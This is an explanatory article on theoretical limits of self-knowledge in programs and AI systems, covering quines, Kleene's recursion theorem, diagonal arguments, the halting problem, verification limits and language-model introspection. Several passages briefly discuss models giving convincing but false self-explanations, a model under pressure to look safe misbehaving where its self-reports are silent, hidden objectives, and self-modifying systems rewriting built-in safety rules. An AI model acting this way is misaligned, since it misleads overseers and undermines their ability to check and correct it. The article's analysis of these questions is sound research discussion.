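# Limits on self-understanding from self-reference, and whether capability must outrun comprehension

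## What self-understanding means, and what the dispute is about

In computer science and philosophy, self-understanding is a system's ability to answer questions about itself, such as what it consists of, what it will do next, whether it will always behave in some required way, and why it acted as it did. A self-model is any representation inside the system that it uses to answer such questions. People have self-models, though often poor ones, and computer programs can have them too. From the 1930s on, logicians and computer scientists proved theorems about what a formal system or a program cannot establish about itself. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from these theorems, and from the amount of computation required and the sheer size of the systems, that no machine can fully understand itself and that the makers of a sufficiently capable machine will not be able to understand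 it either. Other writers accept the theorems but doubt that much follows from them. They think safety requires only a task-relevant self-model, which is a partial one that answers the questions a given purpose requires.

The question matters in practice because developers now train their most capable systems instead of programming them by hand, so they have no design to consult when they want to know what a system will do. They can study the system from outside or ask it about itself. How well either method works depends on which kind of self-knowledge they want, and discussions of the subject often confuse four kinds.

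### Four abilities, and one chess program

A chess program that works by search tries out its own moves from the current position, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the positions it has reached and plays the move that leads to the best one.

Self-description means holding a complete text of one's own program or parameters. The chess program has this ability if it can print its own source code, which takes no skill at chess.

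Self-prediction means stating one's own output before producing it. Here the program would have to name its next move before it starts to search. If it runs the whole search, announces the result and then plays it, it has only reported a decision it had already made.

Self-verification means establishing that one's own behaviour has some property on every input, for instance that the program never makes an illegal move from any position. A million games without an illegal move would be good evidence for this but would not establish it.

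Self-explanation means reporting the actual causes of one's own output, such as why a chess program moved its knight. Writers easily confuse this with showing that the output was correct. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) imagines a superintelligent chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves, and treats such a proof of correctness as the ideal form of explanation. But the proof shows only that the move was good. A program that had copied the sacrifice from a stored game could work out the same twelve moves afterwards and print them, which would justify the move but give a false account of where it came from.

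A limit on one of these abilities need not be a limit on another. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, makes the point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, simply by making the predicted move. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a player stronger than themselves, although they had the full text of the program in front of them. The same reasoning applies to the program's predictions of itself. If it had some quick way of naming the move that its search would find, the search would be a waste of time. (Complete self-prediction also fails for a deeper reason, which a diagonal argument brings out: a proof that builds a case which consults a proposed predictor about itself and then does the opposite.)

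A strategy can be proved to work even when its next move can't be predicted. Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains*, studied a strategy for White in the endgame of king and rook against king. The strategy lists seven kinds of move in order of priority. The most common kind, the "squeeze", is a rook move that shrinks the rectangle open to the black king, and it applies in 116,504 of the 175,168 positions with White to move. Often several squeezes are available, and the strategy wins whichever one White chooses. The three researchers used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the strategy always wins against any defence on any square board larger than three by three. This verification was done by people and their software, and it covered only a simple endgame under rules that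 left out pawns and castling. Still, a chess program could store such a proof and check it, and it would then have verified something about all of its own play in that endgame without predicting any particular game.

A system can also predict and accurately explain its own behavior without anyone understanding much. Janičić and colleagues mention the Lomonosov tablebases, which hold optimal play for every chess endgame with seven or fewer pieces and take up about 140 terabytes. A program that plays from such a table can output its move immediately. It can also output the true reason for the move, which is that the table has a particular entry for that position, but a human player learns nothing from this explanation.

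Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, can give a right answer and a wrong explanation of how they reached it. Anthropic researchers traced the internal computation Claude uses to add 36 and 59 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). One path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model like this could predict its own answer quite reliably, just by doing the sum, and still explain it incorrectly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly distinguishes whether models can describe their own outputs from whether they can describe the internal mechanisms that produce them.

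A self-report can also be true by luck. A chess program that printed "I moved to control the centre" after every move would be right fairly often. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore requires both faithfulness and grounding for introspection. Faithfulness means that the report matches what the model does. Grounding means roughly that the model makes the report because it is true, and not because of some correlation it learned separately.

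### The gap between capability and comprehension

The capability–comprehension gap is the difference between what a system can do and what it, or anyone, can explain or predict about how it does it. The term covers two gaps. The first is between what a system does and its own model of how it works. For example, Claude can add, but its account of how it adds is wrong. The second is between what a system does and what outside observers understand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this second kind when they define an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what "we" understand about how they do it. They warn that it may widen as models grow.

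The two gaps can differ in size. In the addition case, outsiders with instruments had a better account of the computation than the model did. The model could also have the better account. Barez and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. If they do, a model might eventually explain things about itself that its developers could not easily find out. For now, outsiders' understanding is also limited. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

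*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives a reason to distinguish understanding from good performance, a distinction that might otherwise seem artificial. It argues that people came to value understanding as a sign of robust competence, which helped them decide whom to trust and learn from. For that purpose, a person who understands something has to be able to show that understanding and teach it. A machine doesn't have to do either, so its competence can grow in a form that it cannot pass on, and good predictions alone do not settle whether it understands.

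### Why training by optimisation can open the gap

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetical operations controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters, and a modern language model has billions of them. Before training, the parameters do nothing useful. During training, the network produces an output, a scoring rule compares it with what the developers want, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This process repeats an enormous number of times. The developers choose the scoring rule, the data and the general layout of the network, but not the procedure the finished network uses to get its answers.

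The score depends on the output, so two internal procedures that give the same outputs get the same score, even if a person could follow only one of them or the network could correctly report only one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems "are grown more than they are built", and adds that nothing in how they learn or operate is designed to make them understandable to people.

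A language model can learn to produce explanations without learning to understand itself, because training scores an explanation as text, like any other output. Barez and colleagues point out that models are trained to write fluent and knowledgeable answers but not, correspondingly, to report faithfully on themselves, and that rewards for helpfulness can even encourage convincing fabrications. Anthropic suggests a similar reason in the case of the sum, which is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance, so the two skills developed separately.

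Rewarding explanations that look good does not solve the problem, because of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the law to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A measure that usually goes along with what one wants can stop doing so when it is optimised hard. Among ordinary explanations, convincing ones are perhaps more often true, but a training process that rewards convincingness will produce convincing explanations whether or not they are true.

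This shows how training can open a gap, but it falls well short of showing that training must do so. Developers could reward accurate self-reports directly wherever they can check them independently, and Barez and colleagues list several studies in which such training made reports more faithful. Self-reports may also become more accurate without it. In one experiment in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a model trained on a decision task, with no explicit training in self-report, showed a sharp rise in the faithfulness of its self-reports, to 0.83, though this came much later than the decision skill.

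### What a checker can promise

Several of the arguments about self-verification concern a checker, which is a procedure that inspects a program or a single action and approves or rejects it. A checker is sound if it never approves a bad case, and complete if it never rejects a good one. Either property is easy to get alone. For example, the computer scientist Meyer observes in *Soundness and completeness* that a checker that rejects everything is sound. A chess program that used such a checker on its moves would never play an illegal one, but it would lose every game on time because it could never move.

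Which errors count against soundness depends on what we call bad. In Meyer's example, a tool wrongly classifies working code as code that will never run. If the tool only warns programmers about bad style, the mistake is a false alarm, so the tool is incomplete. If the tool belongs to a compiler that deletes unused code, the same mistake removes something the program needs, so the tool is unsound.

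For most interesting properties of programs, no checker can be both sound and complete over all programs. Recent papers extend such results to AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a theorem that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and with a tractable amount of computation. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a related result that any fixed, sound verifier has a complexity limit beyond which it cannot certify even cases that comply. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that would produce the case being tested.

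A sound but incomplete checker will reject some safe systems, which is a serious drawback, but it will not approve a dangerous one. Dangerous systems may still get through if developers tire of this and deploy rejected systems anyway. These results also concern only universal checkers. Meyer stresses that although no general test can decide whether programs halt, analysers can still answer correctly for particular programs, and in practice for very large classes of them. The rook endgame is one example. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* recommends evidence specific to each instance instead of a universal verifier.

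### The positions, and where they part

Yampolskiy holds that the gap is inherent, because advanced systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. Arbital's entry, like Demski and Garrabrant's work on Vingean reflection (reasoning about whether to trust an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict), represents the view that trust is possible even though exact prediction is not. Defenders of partial self-models hold that a system can be safe if it correctly answers the questions on which its safety depends, even if it fails to represent other things about itself. Amodei believes that explanation can keep pace with capability. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on a reliable way of diagnosing problems inside even very advanced models within five to ten years, though he worried that such models might arrive first.

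These views conflict less than their tone suggests. Yampolskiy asks for complete accuracy, while Amodei asks for tools that catch most problems, and both could be right. Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage system that weighs a hundred features of an applicant but explains its decision by the top one or two. He counts this as a failure because the other features also contributed. Those one or two features may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but an auditor looking for concealed discrimination may need the ones the explanation left out.

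The parties still disagree about three matters of fact. One is whether optimisation must produce behaviour that nobody can explain. They agree that training ignores legibility. Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that a system limited to explainable decisions would have to give up the best ones. That claim needs a separate argument, because in some domains the best procedure may be simple.

Another question is how well current language models know themselves. The evidence is experimental, and much of it concerns privileged access. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) calls it a central question whether models have such access when they report on themselves, or whether a different model observing them from outside could produce the same reports.

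The last question is whether the cases a self-model misses are the dangerous ones. If the misses are roughly random, a partial self-model with a good record is very useful, and engineers can allow for its errors as they do for those of any instrument. If the misses are not random, the good record may be misleading. A model under pressure to look safe could come to misbehave in exactly the cases its self-reports omit or misdescribe. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective.

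## Whether a system can hold a complete description of itself

### The regress argument

The oldest argument against complete self-knowledge is that it leads to an infinite regress. If a machine contains a complete model of itself, that model is part of the machine, so it must include a model of itself, and so on without end. According to course slides from the University of Delaware, such a machine would be infinite and therefore not a machine.

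Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, state this as a theorem about "limited self-awareness". They define an agent as aware of something if the agent observes it and has a model that predicts it. They assume that the agent has limited computation and that every process uses at least some minimum amount, so the agent can run only finitely many processes. They first argue that no process can be aware of itself. If it were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on without end, which would require infinitely many results from finite resources.

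They then draw the agent's processes as points, with an arrow from each process to every process it is aware of. If some point has no incoming arrow, nothing in the agent is aware of that process, and the theorem holds. If every point has an incoming arrow, they treat a connected group of points as a single larger process. By the first step, this larger process cannot be aware of itself. They conclude that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of.

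Brcic and Yampolskiy label this a proof sketch, and its second half is the weaker one. If every point in a finite diagram has an incoming arrow, some arrows must form a loop, as when two processes monitor each other. Each process in such a pair has a monitor, and only the pair as a whole lacks one, which may not matter much in practice. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such loops can exist. The first step also requires more than their own account of awareness does. They say that a model is simpler than the process it models. A simpler model can leave out the monitoring or merely note that it is happening, so the regress is a problem only for complete awareness.

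Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that a system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it grows more complex, so a system capable of complete self-analysis could lose this ability by improving. He calls this the "Munchausen obstacle" and compares it to a squirrel's inability to understand a squirrel's brain, but he does not prove it. He also argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the result, and that any external memory it writes to becomes part of the system and must be modeled too.

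### How a program can print itself

The regress argument is right about literal copies. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) includes a lemma stating that a finite text cannot contain an exact copy of itself as a proper part, because the part is shorter than the whole. But a complete description can instead be a recipe for producing the whole text, including the recipe itself.

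A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. Zhang and colleagues give an example in Python, which in slightly simplified form takes two lines:

```
c = 'c = %r\nprint(c %% c)'
print(c % c)
```

The first line stores a string under the name c. This string is a template for the whole program, with a gap, %r, where the string itself belongs. (In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% produces a single percent sign.) In the second line, the expression c % c fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. The result is "c =", followed by the quoted string and then the second line of the program. The print command displays this text, which matches the source code exactly.

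The regress never starts because the template has only a gap where a description of itself would go, and the program fills that gap when it runs. The program uses the same string both as instructions to follow and as text to copy without interpreting. The string has twenty characters and the program about forty, so the description is shorter than the thing it describes.

The University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference* describes another way to avoid the regress, which is to put the model outside the machine. A robot with a transparent front stands before a mirror, sees its own mechanism and copies it onto a board. Yampolskiy's objection would be that the board is now part of the system. That objection works if the model has to include everything currently on the board, since the board would then have to show itself, but not if the model covers only the robot's mechanism, which stays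 the same while the robot writes. Much of the disagreement about the regress comes from confusing a system's program with its state at a given moment.

### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same device in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. He was puzzled that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He imagined an automaton floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of elementary parts that it could pick up and assemble.

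As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the automaton has three working components and a blueprint. The constructor builds whatever machine a blueprint describes, the copier duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and the controller operates the other two. The blueprint describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. When the automaton reproduces, the controller first has the copier make two copies of the blueprint. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The new machine has everything its parent had, so it can repeat the process.

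A blueprint that had to describe itself would bring back the regress. Von Neumann avoided this with the copier, as the quine avoids it with the gap. His design also allows for evolution. If the automaton has a fourth component with some other function, and the blueprint includes it, an accidental change to that part of the blueprint can pass to later generations. Damage to the description of the original three components can leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves.

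### What Kleene's theorem guarantees

Both constructions are instances of a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, dates it to 1938 and states it informally as saying that a program can have access to its own code. More exactly, if a computable procedure f takes the text of any program and always returns the text of a program, then some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. In symbols, this is $\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$, where $\varphi_e$ is the function that e computes.

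To get a quine from the theorem, let f turn any text x into a program that prints x. The theorem then gives a program e that behaves like f(e), the program that prints e, so e prints its own text.

The proof uses a program d(u), defined for any program u, that first runs u on u's own text and then runs the output as a program. Writing out d(u) is mechanical, even if u never finishes. Let v be a program that takes a text x and returns f(d(x)), and let e be d(v). By the definition of d, running e means running v on its own text and then running the output. That output is f(d(v)), which is f(e), so e behaves exactly as f(e) does.

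The theorem guarantees that for any task a program can perform on the text of another program, such as counting its lines or running it for a thousand steps, some program performs that task on its own text. This is true in any standard programming language. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) explains that it is true even of Turing machines, the simple abstract computers of computability theory, which have no built-in facility for recursion. A textbook page from Leipzig University describes such a program as creating its self-knowledge when it runs, by making an inert copy of its own text and then using the copy as data.

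The regress argument therefore fails as an objection to self-description. But Kleene's theorem establishes only that a suitable program exists, not that a program someone has already built can access its own text. Having the text is also not enough to answer every question about it. Yampolskiy observes that people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. Access to one's own text even makes some questions harder to answer, since Keller uses the theorem to build a diagonal argument against a proposed checker.

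### From self-description to self-simulation

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to ask what a system needs to keep improving itself. They start with a procedure that simulates any given program for at most T steps, then apply the theorem to get a program that simulates itself for at most T steps. Some programs never stop, so without this limit the simulator might never return an answer and the theorem would not apply. The design resembles von Neumann's, but a simulator replaces the constructor, and a component that feeds the program's own text to the simulator replaces the copier. A direct simulation takes at least as long as the steps it reproduces, so on the same input the program can only reproduce steps it has already taken.

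The design also includes an evaluator, which scores the simulated run, and a modifier, which uses the score to write a new version of the program. If the new version has the same design, it can repeat the process.

Their first main theorem about these programs is that they can reach any source code through a finite series of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries all possible strings until it finds the right one. It shows that the program can rewrite any part of itself, but not that it would ever improve. Zhang and colleagues infer that no safety rule written into the source has guaranteed protection from within, and they recommend enforcing such rules from outside. An evaluator that rejected harmful changes might still prevent them in practice, though its own code could also be rewritten.

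A second theorem runs in the other direction. If a finite system can make any chosen edit to itself and receives none of its code from outside, it must contain a working body, a description from which it can regenerate that body, and an interpreter for the description. The argument assumes that every modification consists of writing out a whole new program. The system must therefore be able to reproduce the code it leaves unchanged, and it has no room for a literal copy. Software that changes one byte of a file in place need not be able to reproduce the other bytes, so the result depends heavily on what counts as self-modification. The theorem also does not cover a system whose developers give it a copy of its code. Zhang and colleagues accept this exception but say that such a system would not be improving itself autonomously.

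Beyond the theorems, they propose an "introspection threshold", by analogy with von Neumann's critical size. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the self-simulating design. In an informal version, systems below the threshold accumulate errors and stop improving, while systems above it keep making real gains. The theorems do not establish this, because they cover which programs a system can reach, not how well those programs perform.

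The evidence from practice is also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues point out that current self-improvement methods soon level off. In Self-Refine, for example, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but progress stops after a few rounds. Levelling off can have several causes, though. One they discuss is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. They say this would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

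They judge that current language models show only "quasi-introspection", which is fragmentary and approximate self-knowledge in particular domains. They rate the models' knowledge of their own abilities as partial, their prediction of their own behaviour as weak and their detection of their own errors as unreliable. They base this judgement on a review of published experiments and say explicitly that it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They find that the available evidence does not establish that models have crossed the threshold, which is weaker than showing that models cannot cross it.

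### What size rules out

A quine describes its program, which stays fixed while it runs, but not the entire contents of its memory at each moment. No encoding can let an observer that occupies only part of a system's memory distinguish every state of the whole. If the system has N bits of memory and the observer has only n of them, the system can be in $2^N$ states but the observer in only $2^n$. On average, each state of the observer is therefore compatible with $2^{N-n}$ states of the system, which the observer cannot tell apart. In a system of three bits with an observer of two bits, for example, each state of the observer is compatible with two states of the whole.

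*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that includes the observer, whether that system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives essentially the same reason as the counting argument, namely that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

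Adding a component to monitor the rest does not reduce the difference between N and n, because any m bits the monitor adds to the observer are also added to the system. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about adding a "meta-level" component, using a very general model of physical interaction.

Yampolskiy's argument about memory is therefore sound if the self-model has to capture every momentary state. It does not rule out a self-model that records only particular features of the state, since an observer with n bits can store the answers to n yes-or-no questions about the rest of the system. The counting argument also assumes that all $2^N$ states can occur. In a computer that stores two copies of everything, half of the memory is enough to distinguish every state that occurs.

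Even the fixed part of a language model is far too large for the model to read at once. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context is the amount of text it can take in at one time. Suppose the context holds a million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 65,000. Each token then carries at most 16 bits, or two bytes, enough for one parameter. A full context could hold a million parameters, or one in 70,000, with no room left for a question about them. A larger vocabulary would make little difference, because doubling it adds only one bit per token.

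In principle, a model built like a quine could avoid this problem by generating its parameters from a description stored inside it. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such a self-referential system has to hold its functions twice, once in working form and once in the description. Unless the parameters could be compressed, the description would need roughly another 140 gigabytes, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for containing a description of itself.

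A model also does not normally read its own parameters, because they are not part of its input. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models have access to them. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it use tools. This software is ordinary code, and one system, the Gödel Agent, rewrites its own code but not the model that the code calls. If developers gave an agent its model's parameters as a file, it could read them in 70,000 instalments or write programs to analyse them. It would then have the same complete description as its developers, and the same difficulty working out what the numbers do.

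## The diagonal argument against complete self-prediction

### The contrarian program

A system that holds its own complete text still has to work out what it will do. The diagonal argument shows that no procedure can correctly predict what every program will do, because for any predictor we can build a program that the predictor gets wrong.

Let predict be a procedure that takes the text of any program and always returns 0 or 1. Suppose its answer is correct for every program that prints one of those digits and stops. The contrarian program obtains a prediction of its own output and prints the other digit:

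```
text = own_source()
if predict(text) == 1:
    print(0)
else:
    print(1)
```

Kleene's recursion theorem ensures that a program can obtain its own text, so the first line is legitimate. The program prints 0 if predict returns 1, and 1 if predict returns 0. It always prints a digit and stops, so predict should have been right about it, but predict is wrong in both cases.

Suppose, for example, that the predictor works by simulating whatever program it receives. When the contrarian program calls it, it simulates the contrarian program, which calls the predictor again, which starts another simulation, and so on. To guarantee an answer, the predictor needs a limit on the number of steps and a default answer to return when it reaches the limit. If the default is 0, the contrarian program prints 1. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because changing the default to 1 makes the contrarian program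 print 0.

A second predictor could get this program right by running the first predictor on it and reversing the answer, but it would be wrong about a contrarian program built from the second predictor. Every predictor is therefore wrong about at least one program, though no single program makes every predictor wrong.

The argument is called "diagonal" because it can be drawn as a table. Each row represents a predictor, and the column with the same number represents its contrarian program. Each cell contains the forecast that the row's predictor makes for the column's program. The cells on the diagonal therefore contain each predictor's forecast for its own contrarian program, which prints the opposite. Georg Cantor used a similar table in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence made of two symbols.

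Many programs can predict themselves perfectly. For example, a program that always prints 0 can correctly predict that it will print 0. The diagonal argument rules out a predictor that is correct about every program containing it, because some of those programs can use its prediction to do the opposite.

### The halting problem

Alan Turing's 1936 result, in its usual textbook form, is that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. Suppose such a procedure existed and took a program's text as input. Someone could then write a program that obtains its own text and runs the procedure on it. The program enters an endless loop if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure is always correct.

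The two proofs have the same form, but they concern different kinds of questions. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) points out that anyone can find the state of a program after a trillion steps by running it for that long, but that running it for any length of time may not settle whether it will ever stop. He concludes that the halting problem has no bearing on predicting an event at a known time. The contrarian program does concern such an event, because it finishes a few steps after its predictor does. Its predictor cannot correctly predict what it will print, although anyone can find out by waiting for it to finish.

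### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers met the same difficulty in physics. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and claimed that nothing would be uncertain to it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines connecting this intellect to a box with a red light and a green light. When the box receives the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Such a box would be easy to build and is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix its state at every later time. Yet the intellect cannot give the box a correct prediction of which light it will flash.

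The modern debate began with Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits prediction. In one argument, he used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to claim that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a certain undecidable question about the information it held. A simple redesign avoids this problem, because a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message is easy to predict. From 1960, Donald MacKay tried to reconcile free will with determinism by arguing that brain states remain "logically indeterminate" until the moment of choice. But the ability to defy predictions is not evidence of free will, because a machine as simple as Ismael's box has it too.

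Michael Scriven's 1965 paper introduced an agent who sets out to defy predictions. In his version, nobody tells the agent the prediction, but the agent can work it out because it has the same information and abilities as the predictor. Scriven inferred that the available information could not imply the agent's choice. This inference confuses what the information implies with what the predictor can derive from it. The information may imply the choice even though any prediction the predictor makes will be false.

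Syrakos considers a later explanation, by Rummens and Cuypers in 2010, mostly correct. It reduces the paradox to two conditions: the predicted system learns the prediction before it acts, and it does the opposite of any prediction it learns. Suppose the prediction P and the action A can each be 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the two conditions make A = 1 − P, and neither value of P satisfies both equations.

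This account separates external predictors from embedded ones. An external predictor is outside the universe it predicts, so its forecast has no effect there. It can calculate from the initial state and the laws that the predictor inside will predict 0 and that the box will therefore do 1, and so it can correctly forecast 1. An embedded predictor's forecast is one of the events that the laws determine. The initial state already fixes both P and A, so the predictor can't adjust either one to make them agree. Whether they agree depends on the circumstances. In astronomy they usually do, because the calculations have almost no effect on the planets. For example, the gravitational pull on Jupiter from a computer calculating its orbit is far too small to matter.

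David Lewis and Jane Richardson in 1966, and I. J. Good in 1971, traced the paradox to calculating speed. On their view, the predictor works out how the other system will react to a first prediction and privately revises that prediction, the other system anticipates the revision, and the faster of the two wins. The reply is to make the predictor commit itself at a fixed moment some time before the action. However fast it is, it then has only two possible answers, and the other system has time to falsify either. Without a fixed moment, an infinitely fast predictor could beat a slower system, but only by waiting until that system no longer had time to react, which is hardly prediction. Ismael makes the same point by saying that the relevant order is causal. The box acts after it receives the prediction, so extra computing power cannot put the predictor ahead of it.

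Ismael also argues that a predictor inside the universe could never know enough, because however many past events it knows about, something else might still interfere and lead to a different future. To rule this out, it would have to know that its list of events was complete, which no collection of local facts can establish. Syrakos thinks this is the wrong explanation for why prediction fails. He is right about the box of lights, since even complete knowledge would not help a predictor that has to tell the box its answer.

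Syrakos describes a similar device, in which pressing a green button lights a red bulb and pressing a red button lights a green one. A demon with full knowledge of the wiring has to indicate its prediction by pressing the button of the matching colour. It can know which bulb will light, but it can't indicate this correctly. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting so as to disprove it. This resolves the supposed conflict with determinism, but complete self-prediction still fails, because a contrarian system that has worked out what it will do cannot say so correctly.

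### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the physicist David Wolpert gives the argument a mathematical form that does not mention programs. He starts from a set U of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.

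Let Γ be any feature of the histories that takes at least two values, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if for each value γ there is a setup x such that, in every history where X = x, the answer Y is +1 exactly when Γ = γ. In other words, whichever value we ask about, some setup guarantees the right answer. Wolpert gives an example with only three histories:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Feature Γ |
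|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In setup 1, the device correctly answers whether Γ is 1, saying yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device correctly answers that Γ is not 2. The device therefore infers Γ, although its second answer could hardly have been wrong. Wolpert accepts that a device can satisfy this definition of inference by being right by accident. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because a device that fails such a lenient test would also fail a stricter one.

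His first theorem is that every device fails to infer some feature. In the proof, Γ is the device's own answer Y, and the device must say whether Y is −1, which amounts to answering the question "Will you say no?" To be correct, it would have to answer +1 exactly when its answer is −1, which cannot happen in any history.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) also gives a version of the argument about the physical world. It concerns a deterministic, classical universe that contains a computer. H is the set of states that the universe can be in at one o'clock if the computer displays "yes" at noon. In the morning, someone asks the computer whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If it displays "yes" at noon, the universe will be inside H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside. The displayed answer is wrong either way, even if the computer's program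 contains the correct one.

The proof needs only a device with two possible answers and a universe that contains the device. It does not use infinite sets, particular laws of physics or steps of computation, so it holds even in a universe with finitely many histories and for a hypothetical machine more powerful than any Turing machine. Such a machine might solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but its own answers would still be events in the universe, and people could ask it about them. Adding a second demon to Laplace's for the questions the first cannot answer correctly, with an overseer to choose between them, would not help, because the whole team counts as one device.

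A second theorem shows that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's answers. Wolpert calls devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose two such devices could infer each other. The first would have a setup that correctly answers whether the second's answer is yes, which guarantees $Y_1 = Y_2$. The second would have a setup that correctly answers whether the first's answer is no, which guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history $Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible.

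One of the devices may still infer the other, so the theorem allows one-way monitoring. Brcic and Yampolskiy left open whether an agent's processes could all be aware of one another in a loop. They cannot if awareness requires infallible inference and every combination of setups can occur, because the proof for two devices extends to a ring of any length in which each device infers the next.

Wolpert also derives a limit on devices that are sometimes wrong. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose each device has two equally likely setups, and the two devices' setups are independent. The product of their accuracies is then at most 1/4, so at least one device must often be wrong. Two devices can reach this limit with an accuracy of 1/2 each if each always answers one of its two questions about the other correctly and guesses at the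 second.

Wolpert nevertheless says the limits often do not matter in practice, because people usually want a device that answers a particular set of questions. For any single feature of the universe, there is a possible device that infers it.

### A causal loop within one run

In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) state an exact condition under which the control system in a computer-controlled laboratory experiment can obtain a prediction of the result in time to act on it. The predictor must always answer within a declared number of steps. Within a single run, the control system must be able to execute the predictor on a description of the experiment in progress and use the predicted bit to change a setting before the final reading. For any such predictor, Wani and colleagues construct an experiment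 whose recorded bit is the opposite of the predicted one.

They propose a demonstration with a single photon in an interferometer, an instrument that splits the photon's path in two and recombines the parts. A phase setting of 0 sends the photon to one detector and a setting of π sends it to the other. The controller runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, reads off the predicted detector, and chooses the setting that sends the photon to the other one. The design includes a delay so that the photon travels for longer than the controller needs to do this. Nobody has yet reported carrying out the experiment. Its logic does not depend on quantum mechanics, because in the ideal case each setting has a certain outcome, and Ismael's two lights would work equally well.

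A predictor that tosses coins does no better within the run, because the controller reverses whichever bit the predictor actually produces. (A separate copy that tossed its own fair coin would be right half the time, by luck.)

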